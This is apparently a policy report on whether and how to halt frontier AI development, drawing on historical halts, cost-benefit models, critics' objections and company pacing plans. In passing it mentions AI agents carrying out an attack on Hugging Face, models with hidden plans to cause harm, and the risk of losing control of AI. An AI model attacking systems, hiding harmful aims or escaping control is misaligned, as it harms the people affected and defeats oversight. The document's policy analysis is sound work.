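After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries made it a crime to clone a person. The UK's 2001 law carried a sentence of up to ten years in prison. The UN adopted only a non-binding declaration, and the US Congress never agreed on a criminal ban, but there is no good evidence that anyone has cloned a human being. Grace (2022) pointed out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that countries have barely pursued cloning or genetic modification of people, even though doing so might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to refrain.

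Editing an embryo's genes raises a further worry because later generations inherit the changes. Scientists responded much as they had in 1974, with informal discussions, a published call for a ban and then a conference, according to *Trust in Science*, a 2017 article on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The organisers of a summit in December 2015 said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the method was safe and there was "broad societal consensus". The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets nearly the same two conditions.

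Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of the plan, but none had made it public. China's rules forbade the experiment, but it was not a specific crime, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made such experiments a specific crime.

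Other scientists condemned the experiment, and most countries kept their bans. Embryo testing already lets most couples avoid passing on a serious inherited disease, so few have much need for editing. That may change. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

The ban on gene-edited babies could survive one violation because that violation affected only a few children. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) warned that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, even rules as strong as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

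### Risky virus research

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House suspended new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. Such work is often called gain-of-function research. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials began to review risky proposals one by one. In May 2025, President Trump suspended federal funding for a wider range of dangerous experiments until agencies had a new policy.

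The 2014 pause applied to work "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more dangerous virus, so officials had to predict the results of experiments. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a project with the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of bat coronaviruses. One of the hybrid viruses later made mice sicker than the original had. AI regulators would face the same difficulty if they had to decide before a training run whether the model would gain a dangerous skill.

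More research did not settle the argument over these experiments. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, a 2026 article by founding members of a US biosecurity advisory board, attributes much of the disagreement to values. Well-informed people can agree on the facts and still disagree about how much risk to take for a possible vaccine.

The government could stop this research by withholding money because it funded the work, but private laboratories could carry on. Frontier AI companies raise their own money, so a funding pause would barely affect them.

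### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The treaty took effect in 1975 and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It has 188 parties but no verification system, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify. The superpowers could give up biological weapons more easily because they had nuclear ones.

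The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident 13 years later, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Two senior scientists defected, and the second, Kanatjan Alibekov, gave an account in 1992 that helped convince Britain and the United States that offensive work was continuing. Both governments were still challenging Russia about it in 1993, according to *Nuclear blindness*, a history of the programme.

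Defenders of the convention can fairly point out that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological weapon since 1975. But a treaty can discourage use without stopping development, and a ban on superintelligence would have to stop development. Insiders eventually exposed the Soviet programme, but the first senior defector left in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat was created, whereas AI whistleblowers might have only months to expose a violation.

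### Nuclear tests

Nuclear tests are much easier to detect. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after years of public fear about radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Fallout decreased, but the arms race continued, with the three original parties testing underground. The United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 tests after signing.

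The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban every nuclear explosion. It has never formally taken effect, because eight of the states that must ratify it have not done so and a ninth, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification. The treaty's network of more than 300 stations monitors for explosions and samples the air. It detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017 but could not prevent them. The major nuclear powers gave up explosive tests in the 1990s partly because they had data from hundreds of earlier ones and could simulate explosions on computers.

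An earlier and more ambitious proposal, the Baruch Plan, had failed. In 1946 the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but wanted controls in place before it gave up its own bombs. The Soviet Union refused. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars have concluded from this episode that a disruptive technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, but that rivals are unlikely to accept one that preserves another country's lead. By 1963 both superpowers had large arsenals, so a test ban did not leave either of them without nuclear weapons.

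### Mirror bacteria

The closest parallel to a ban on superintelligence comes from research on mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of life's molecules could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and it would have no natural predators.

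In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working toward mirror cells, wrote in *Science* that nobody should create one unless new data dispelled concerns about the dangers. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on meetings in Japan, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) both repeat the scientists' estimate that mirror life could be possible in 10 to 30 years. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the scientists' recommendations in September 2025, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. That article also quotes notes from a British government meeting, which concluded that many of the risks would remain unclear unless someone made the organism.

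Nobody has broken this halt, because nobody has yet been able to. The difficult decisions will be about earlier steps in the research. Mirror-image molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, and researchers disagree about whether to stop before anyone builds a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Supporters of the halt have one great advantage over campaigners for an AI halt, which is that they are asking scientists to give up a distant project that no company depends on.

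### The request to stop breaking codes

In the most recent case, the New York Times reported in December 2026 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that Google was involved to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption in question but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

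In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later the NSA was disputing the reports, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

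VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. If any did, the public does not know which work stopped or for how long. A private request to a few companies is quick and needs no legal definition, but outsiders can't tell whether it worked. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". These claims rest on one outlet's reporting. If they are right, the government has more practical influence over unreleased models than its published powers suggest.

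A pause here would at least have had a clear purpose, because each month of delay would have given more organisations time to move to newer encryption standards. Those standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them by mid-2027. Nobody has a comparable remedy for superintelligence that is ready and only needs time to install.

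### Which conditions help?

Five conditions could make a halt easier to keep. The scores in this table are rough judgements.

| Halted work | Small commercial value | Few capable actors | Easy to see | Shared horror | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | At first | Yes | No, but the field was small | Partly | Weakened bacteria |
| Cloning and embryo editing | Mostly | No | No | Yes | Embryo testing |
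| Gain-of-function research | Yes | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Safer experiments, for some questions |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | No | Yes | Nuclear weapons, for a few states |
| Nuclear tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Underground tests, then simulation |
| Mirror bacteria | So far | Nobody yet | No | Among specialists | Mirror molecules made chemically |
| AI code-breaking | Yes | Yes, for now | No | Among officials | Newer encryption |
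| Superintelligence | No | Yes, for now | Only large training runs | Disputed | Narrow tools, for some uses |

Superintelligence compares least favorably with technologies that societies have held back when it comes to commercial value. Korzekwa drew lessons from his colleague Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of three such technologies: nuclear power, geoengineering, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. All three could be very valuable, but much of the benefit would go to people other than the developer. An oil company that cooled the planet, for example, could not charge everyone who benefited. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that societies strongly resisted temptation in these three cases. AI companies can charge for each improvement as they make it, so they face a stronger temptation.

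Only a few companies can currently afford frontier training, and it takes place in large data centres. Better methods could change both conditions. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of a halt based on the draft treaty, argues that if someone had already built a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters able to run it. A halt that began before such a model existed would therefore be much easier to enforce.

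The effects of public horror are harder to predict. Opponents of nuclear power still cite accidents from decades ago, so a serious AI disaster could change opinion for a long time, but it might not lead to sensible rules. Korzekwa notes that Chernobyl was a strong reason to make reactors safer, but much of the public concluded that nuclear power should end altogether. A taboo among scientists can also collapse quickly. Few studied cooling the planet with aerosols until Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the annual number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

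The substitutes for superintelligence are incomplete. A company that wants to automate all its office work would not consider a narrow system such as AlphaFold a replacement. Nuclear testing is the only case that meets all five conditions, but several states still tested.

### Are these cases typical?

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argued in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often societies hold back from developing a technology, because new weapons are remembered and abandoned designs get little notice. Maas lists dozens of examples, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", and the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. In some cases the main reason was cost or a rivalry between officials, but in a few, people were worried about the risk.

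Grace reached a similar conclusion from technologies that caution has slowed. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. Grace suspects that economic forces are weaker than people think. She adds that if a superintelligence would probably destroy its makers, they would not profit from building one and would do it only by mistake. But company leaders can disagree about that probability, and some may accept a risk that others would not.

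A list of successful halts is a biased sample. If eight of ten successful halts involved few capable actors, but so did 72 of 90 failed ones, the share is 80 percent in both groups and having few actors made no difference. Many technologies on these lists may also have been poor ones. Maas attributes the failure of electric cars to compete with petrol cars in the early twentieth century to fashion, but weak batteries explain it at least as well. Secret violations can also make a failed halt look successful. In 1978 an outsider could easily have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, although the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

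AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* addresses part of the objection by looking only for cases in which someone could expect to gain substantially but held back because of harm to others. A complete count of attempts is better still. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. About ten states have built a bomb, so roughly 70 percent stopped before building one. That is good evidence that states can resist a powerful technology, although many did so under pressure from an ally that already had the weapon.

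Restraint by most developers would be a poor result for superintelligence, because a single developer could defeat the halt by building it. If five companies or states were able to build it, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all five would hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. The chances would not be independent in practice, since a treaty might improve them all at once and one defection might persuade the others to race.

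Maas also thinks AI lacks several features that made past technologies easier to abandon. Many of those technologies required years of work before they yielded a useful product, and a single institution often controlled the whole project, so one decision could end it. AI companies sell products at every stage of development, and no single institution controls the field. Maas therefore treats restraint as a backup strategy that deserves study, and warns that past cases are not a reliable blueprint for it.

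## What would a halt cost, and could it make things worse?

Most halts that lasted gave up little of value. A halt to frontier AI could give up much more, because the systems that frighten its advocates might also cure diseases and make people richer. Critics add that a badly designed halt could increase the danger it was supposed to reduce.

### What would people give up?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, condemned Sanders and Casar's bill on the day they announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower families' costs. Even Amodei, who wants a slower pace, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He recalls that his father died of a disease that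 doctors could cure a few years later.

Castro called AI's benefits "already tangible" and many of its worst risks "speculative". But the tangible benefits come from existing AI, most of which people could keep using during a halt. The benefits of future systems are predictions, as are the risks.

Some of the best evidence of AI's medical benefits also comes from narrow tools that no current proposal targets. Insilico Medicine used specialised AI to design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The company took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug, but testing in people had already taken more than three years, and larger trials still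 lay ahead. Faster trials might therefore help patients more than better AI for designing drugs.

The case for general systems is stronger in mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased general models to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and a pause would stop companies from improving models of that kind.

Estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in a 2025 paper that AI would raise productivity by at most about 0.7 percent in total over ten years, but he based this on what AI could do before the agents of 2026. At the other extreme, Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, cites a tentative 30 percent chance that the economy will grow by more than 30 percent a year for at least a decade before 2100. If AI added one percentage point to annual growth, a year's delay would leave world output about 1 percent lower in later years, or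 roughly $1.2 trillion a year at the economy's present size.

Investors would lose money much sooner. Axios considers about 40 percent of the stock market dependent on AI. If a halt halved the value of those stocks, the whole market would fall by about 20 percent. Part of that loss would not reduce what the economy can produce, because companies could still run existing models in their data centres and spend uncommitted money on something else. But a crash that large could still cause a recession.

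### How much safety would a year have to buy?

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would have prevented a fraction *f* of the deaths that occur because it arrives a year late. The delay then costs 60*f* million lives. If the delay also reduces the chance of human extinction by Δ, it saves an average of 8,200Δ million of the 8.2 billion people now alive. It is worthwhile when

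Δ > 60*f* / 8,200.

If AI would have prevented every death (*f* = 1), a year's delay has to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.73 percentage points. But *f* is probably well below 1, because treatments take time to reach people and medicine can't prevent every death.

| Assumption | Reduction in risk needed for each year of delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents all deaths (*f* = 1) | 0.73 points |
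| AI prevents half of them (*f* = 0.5) | 0.37 points |
| AI prevents a tenth (*f* = 0.1) | 0.07 points |
| *f* = 1, counting 13 billion people born over the next century | 0.28 points |
| *f* = 1, with a 50% chance that the delay does nothing for safety | 1.46 points |
| *f* = 1, with a 40% chance that the delay adds 2 points of risk | 2.55 points |

The figures in the last two rows are the reductions the delay must achieve if it works. Both rows assume that a failed delay still postpones the cures. If developers ignored the law, the cures would arrive on time and fewer people would die because of the delay.

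The calculation also limits how long a halt can be worthwhile. A halt can't remove more risk than there is, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent should accept at most 6.8 years of delay at *f* = 1, even if the delay made AI perfectly safe. At the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the limit is about six months. Both limits are ten times as long at *f* = 0.1. The draft treaty's halt might last decades, and a 30-year halt would have to reduce the risk by 22 percentage points to be worthwhile at *f* = 1. People who think extinction is nearly certain could easily justify a halt that long, but most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 could not, unless they give great weight to future generations or expect AI to save few lives.

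Counting lives equally also leaves out a disagreement about how much a person loses by dying. Many people who die in a given year are old. If AI would give them another 10 years, while the average person has 40 left, the threshold at *f* = 1 falls to 0.18 points. If it would give everyone centuries of healthy life, an 80-year-old loses as much as anyone else by dying just before it arrives.

When US agencies write safety rules, they generally value preventing one death at $10 million, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). By that standard, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. The economist Charles Jones concludes that even a 1 percent risk from AI justifies measures that are large in economic terms. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary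 cost-benefit analysis supports preventing catastrophes without any appeal to the distant future. These arguments strongly support spending much more on safety, but they are weaker support for a halt, because a halt would mean lost lives as well as lost money.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the danger of superintelligent AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only people alive today and assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. With superintelligence they would have 1,400, because medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's.

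Suppose the only choice is between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. Launching gives people a longer expected life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where 1,400 is the number of years they can expect to live if they survive the launch and 40 is the number without it. This holds for any risk below 97 percent. The limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

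Waiting is a third option, because safety research might reduce the risk in the meantime. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ = 1/40 the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 the rate afterwards. The best delay is then

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help. For a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent of its value each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best delay is 0.67 years, or eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results for the same rate of progress:

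| Risk today | All years count equally | Later years count 3% less per year | Also, life after launch is twice as good | Also, people dislike gambling with their lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

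However, the death rate in this model overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, but this rate implies 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number.

If the earlier calculation uses 60 million deaths a year, the best delay for a 20 percent risk is roughly ten years instead of eight months. The first year of research reduces the risk by two percentage points, much more than the 0.73 needed to justify waiting, and waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to about 7 percent. For a 5 percent risk, the first year removes only half a point, so launching at once is still better if *f* is close to 1.

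Based on his more detailed models, Bostrom suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can examine the system and use it as an assistant. Progress would be fastest in the first weeks or months, remain fast for about a year and then slow down. A rule that allowed a launch when safety tests went well and required a longer wait when they didn't would be better than a fixed date.

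In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, most people's actual preferences and their consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. Another critic pointed out that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people. His own paper does not recommend a particular policy, and in 2003 he had argued that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity more likely to survive.

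People's interests also differ. A healthy 20-year-old has roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying this year, so even a tiny gain in safety justifies waiting a year. Someone with a 5 percent chance would need a gain of about five percentage points. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have the least time to wait.

### Would chips and ideas pile up?

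The calculations so far mostly assume that a delay makes AI safer. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued that it would make AI less safe. She wrote six months after the open letter calling for a pause, when GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market, but critics of a pause still make most of her arguments.

A halt could make things worse by creating an overhang, meaning unused hardware or ideas that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. After 2006, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, after a ten-year pause that covered only models, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power. If a government lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately train far stronger models and would have little time to learn from each step.

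The number of chips could grow much faster than their quality. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of pacing, assumes a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, computing power would grow 64-fold during a three-year pause, compared with 2.3-fold from better value for money alone. In practice, companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, though they would still need some to serve customers.

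Gan also shows how a laboratory could use the extra chips for safety. A laboratory that started a year late would have four times as much computing power, so it could keep its original pace of development with an eighth of its chips instead of half, which would free three-eighths of them for safety research. The jump happens only if the laboratory puts half of its larger stock into new models, and regulators could prevent that by raising the legal limit in steps. If the limit doubled every six months, developers would take three years to use up a 64-fold overhang.

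Better methods are harder to release gradually, since everyone can use them as soon as they are known. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well as chips. Sanders and Casar's pause would let researchers keep improving methods with training runs just below 10^25 operations, so it might create a larger overhang of ideas than the draft treaty.

Belrose doubted that politicians would keep to a gradual schedule for lifting a pause while rivals were catching up and the public was divided. That is a reasonable worry, and no AI pause has lasted long enough to test it. But she compared the jump in capabilities after a pause with the steady progress she expected by default, and automated research has made steady progress less likely. The jump would also mostly return developers to where they would have been without a pause. It would make the world less safe only if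 the danger of moving faster at the end outweighed the benefit of what people learned during the pause.

### Would less careful developers take over?

A national halt stops only the companies that obey it. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to rent computing power abroad, and the researchers who cared least about safety to work for foreign companies, perhaps remotely. Belrose also expected other governments to invest more while the leading developers were halted.

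Illegal laboratories would struggle to reach the frontier, because they would need to rent thousands of chips without anyone noticing. Legal foreign competitors are a much bigger problem. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. After that, a national halt would leave decisions about safety to whoever had refused to stop.

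Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new agency and ends when a competitor catches up. It would be very short because the leaders are only months apart. This objection is therefore strong against a long halt in one country but much weaker against a brief one, or against an international halt that countries can verify. The leaders' caution also has limits, since the attack on Hugging Face came from a leading laboratory.

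### Would the work move into secret state projects?

Governments might exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies from a halt. Bostrom warns that AI work would then move from civilian companies to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less outside scrutiny. A small group that controlled the only advanced AI could use it to seize power, and a secret project might have fewer people able to notice a safety problem.

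Most of the evidence for this risk is historical, such as the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. The NSA's reported request to the AI companies is a much milder example, but it shows that officials can quickly come to want restrictions on knowledge that matters for security.

ControlAI's draft would reduce the danger by binding the British state. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence for every "person or entity", which may not cover the US government. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the US Supreme Court repeated its usual presumption that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government. Congress could avoid the problem by naming federal agencies in the ban and giving inspectors with security clearances access to their data centres.

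A secret project is possible without a halt too, and might be easier to hide among dozens of legal ones, because during a halt any large training cluster would be suspicious. But a legal industry gives the public some idea of what the technology can do, and the public would lose that source of information if a halt stopped companies but left the state free to continue.

### Would enforcing a halt concentrate power?

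Belrose opposed even a perfectly enforced global pause, because she thought the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. Supporters can point out that international inspectors have checked nuclear facilities for decades without taking control of the countries they visit. Monitoring only groups of chips large enough to train a frontier model would also barely affect ordinary people, who don't need that many.

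The danger of abuse grows as the limit on computing power falls, and the draft treaty would already have officials monitoring small clusters and individual researchers. A short halt limited to very large training runs would need far less surveillance than one that lasted for decades. Courts could also limit abuse if companies had a clear right of appeal.

A halt might also last longer than intended. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, distinguished moratoriums that governments soon lifted, such as those on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, from those that became indefinite bans. Bostrom suggests that leaders might keep postponing the launch because, each time the planned date arrived, they would see an immediate danger and a distant benefit.

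On his assumptions, a permanent ban would deprive people now alive of 1,360 of their possible 1,400 years of life. A 1 percent chance that a pause became permanent would then be nearly as bad for them as a 1 percent chance of extinction. The loss looks much smaller to anyone who doubts the 1,400-year figure. Even so, the risk of a permanent pause makes an expiry date valuable, especially if legislators must vote to renew the pause. But a fixed date could end the pause before anyone knew how to control the systems.

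A race to superintelligence could concentrate power too, because the first company or government to control a superintelligent system might be able to overrule everyone else. That danger should be weighed against the powers needed to prevent it. Licensing could also favour large companies, which can afford it more easily than smaller rivals.

### Would safety researchers lose the models they need?

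Researchers improve safety methods by trying them, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Belrose argued that a pause would break this cycle by leaving them with models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already control fairly well. She pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers relied mostly on theory and toy experiments. In her view, they produced little of use during this earlier "pause" and spread several misleading ideas.

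Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". The July attack supports his view, because researchers could study the agents' behaviour for a long time without training anything stronger. It also undermines Belrose's confidence that standard training would almost always remove hidden plans to cause harm.

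Part of her argument still holds. A method that works on today's models might fail on a much more capable one, and nobody could find out during a halt. Bostrom would therefore rather pause after AGI exists. Scher and colleagues would stop earlier, because developers can't reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They also argue that a laboratory that waited for the most informative system might lose control of it before stopping.

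Gan's model gives some idea of the stakes of this choice. It covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Gan assumes that, without a pause, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control. Both figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project and are much more pessimistic than most surveys. In the model, a pause lasts 12 months, and the laboratory moves the computing power it was using to build stronger models into safety research.

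If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results remain useful, pausing at the start works best and reduces the risk to 15 percent. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what people learn at the start is useless by then, the best time to pause is just after month nine. That reduces the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start. Pausing too late is much worse than pausing too early. In the first case, a pause that begins after about month 17 increases the risk, because the laboratory is already running a hazardous model and has little development left to make safer.

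### Would anyone use the extra time well?

A halt to training frees many chips, which a company would usually prefer to use for serving paying customers. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the danger of later models by about 40 percent if all the chips serve customers, and by about 89 percent if the chips that had been building stronger models go to safety research instead. Most of the pause's value therefore depends on how the freed chips are used, which a simple ban on training would let the company decide.

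The main proposals do little about this. Sanders and Casar's pause could end without any progress in safety research, and ControlAI's draft does not require companies to do safety research. A minimum safety budget, like the one Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed, would be most useful during a pause. It would also be easier to meet then, because companies would have idle chips and researchers.

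Extra time also can't help much if the problem is too hard. Gan calculates that keeping the monthly risk from each of three leading companies to about 1.6 percent would require safety research to make the final model 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger nearly six times. If laboratories devoted all their computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep the risk that low without delaying AI by more than a year. If research achieved nothing, a pause would only give existing models more time to cause harm.

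The safest version of a halt in Gan's model devotes a year entirely to safety research and then resumes development, with every spare chip still going to safety. This would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent even if research were only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. But customers would receive no AI services from the laboratory for 30 months, which few companies or voters would accept. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, a plan with seven and a half months of safety research also leaves an 8 percent risk, and customers lose about 4 percent of the value of five years of services.

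Castro wants safety research to continue alongside more capable AI, without a ban. That would work if safety research advanced at least as fast as the danger, but nobody has measured its productivity well enough to tell whether it would. A government could start with a pause of several months, require companies to use their idle chips for safety research, and ask independent evaluators whether the results justified an extension. It would need to choose the tests for an extension before the pause began, because companies would want to resume work over the objections of many campaigners.

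## Could voluntary pacing by the companies replace a law?

A company can slow down as soon as its leaders decide to, while a government needs months or years to pass a law and set up an agency. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted to slow down. But their plan depends on rivals doing the same, and partly on help from governments. Even the man who proposed it did not offer it as a substitute for legislation.

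### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind about speed: AI's growing part in building new AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. Training would continue under his plan, and so would technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

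1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the same continuing access as its employees. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination within democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
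3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Amodei called on governments to require other companies to match it. He ranked possible global agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing every model before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compared the speed limit with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

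Other company leaders replied the same day. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026). Altman had already told a podcast in July that AI might have to slow down so that society had time "to harden" against its new abilities, Axios reported. He also told staff that OpenAI was considering slower development, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

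By that evening, two companies had promised to let observers in. Neither had said how much slower it would go, or from when.

### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

A company can lawfully slow down on its own, but an agreement among companies to slow down together might violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a classic example. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

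Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and nobody could defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled on the question. If customers or other private plaintiffs sued over a pause and won, they could collect three times their losses.

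The antitrust risk of voluntary pacing depends on how the scheme is designed. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. Such a scheme works better when the companies bind themselves to it more firmly, but this also makes it look more like a cartel. Notifying one another, checking one another and punishing defectors would all help to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

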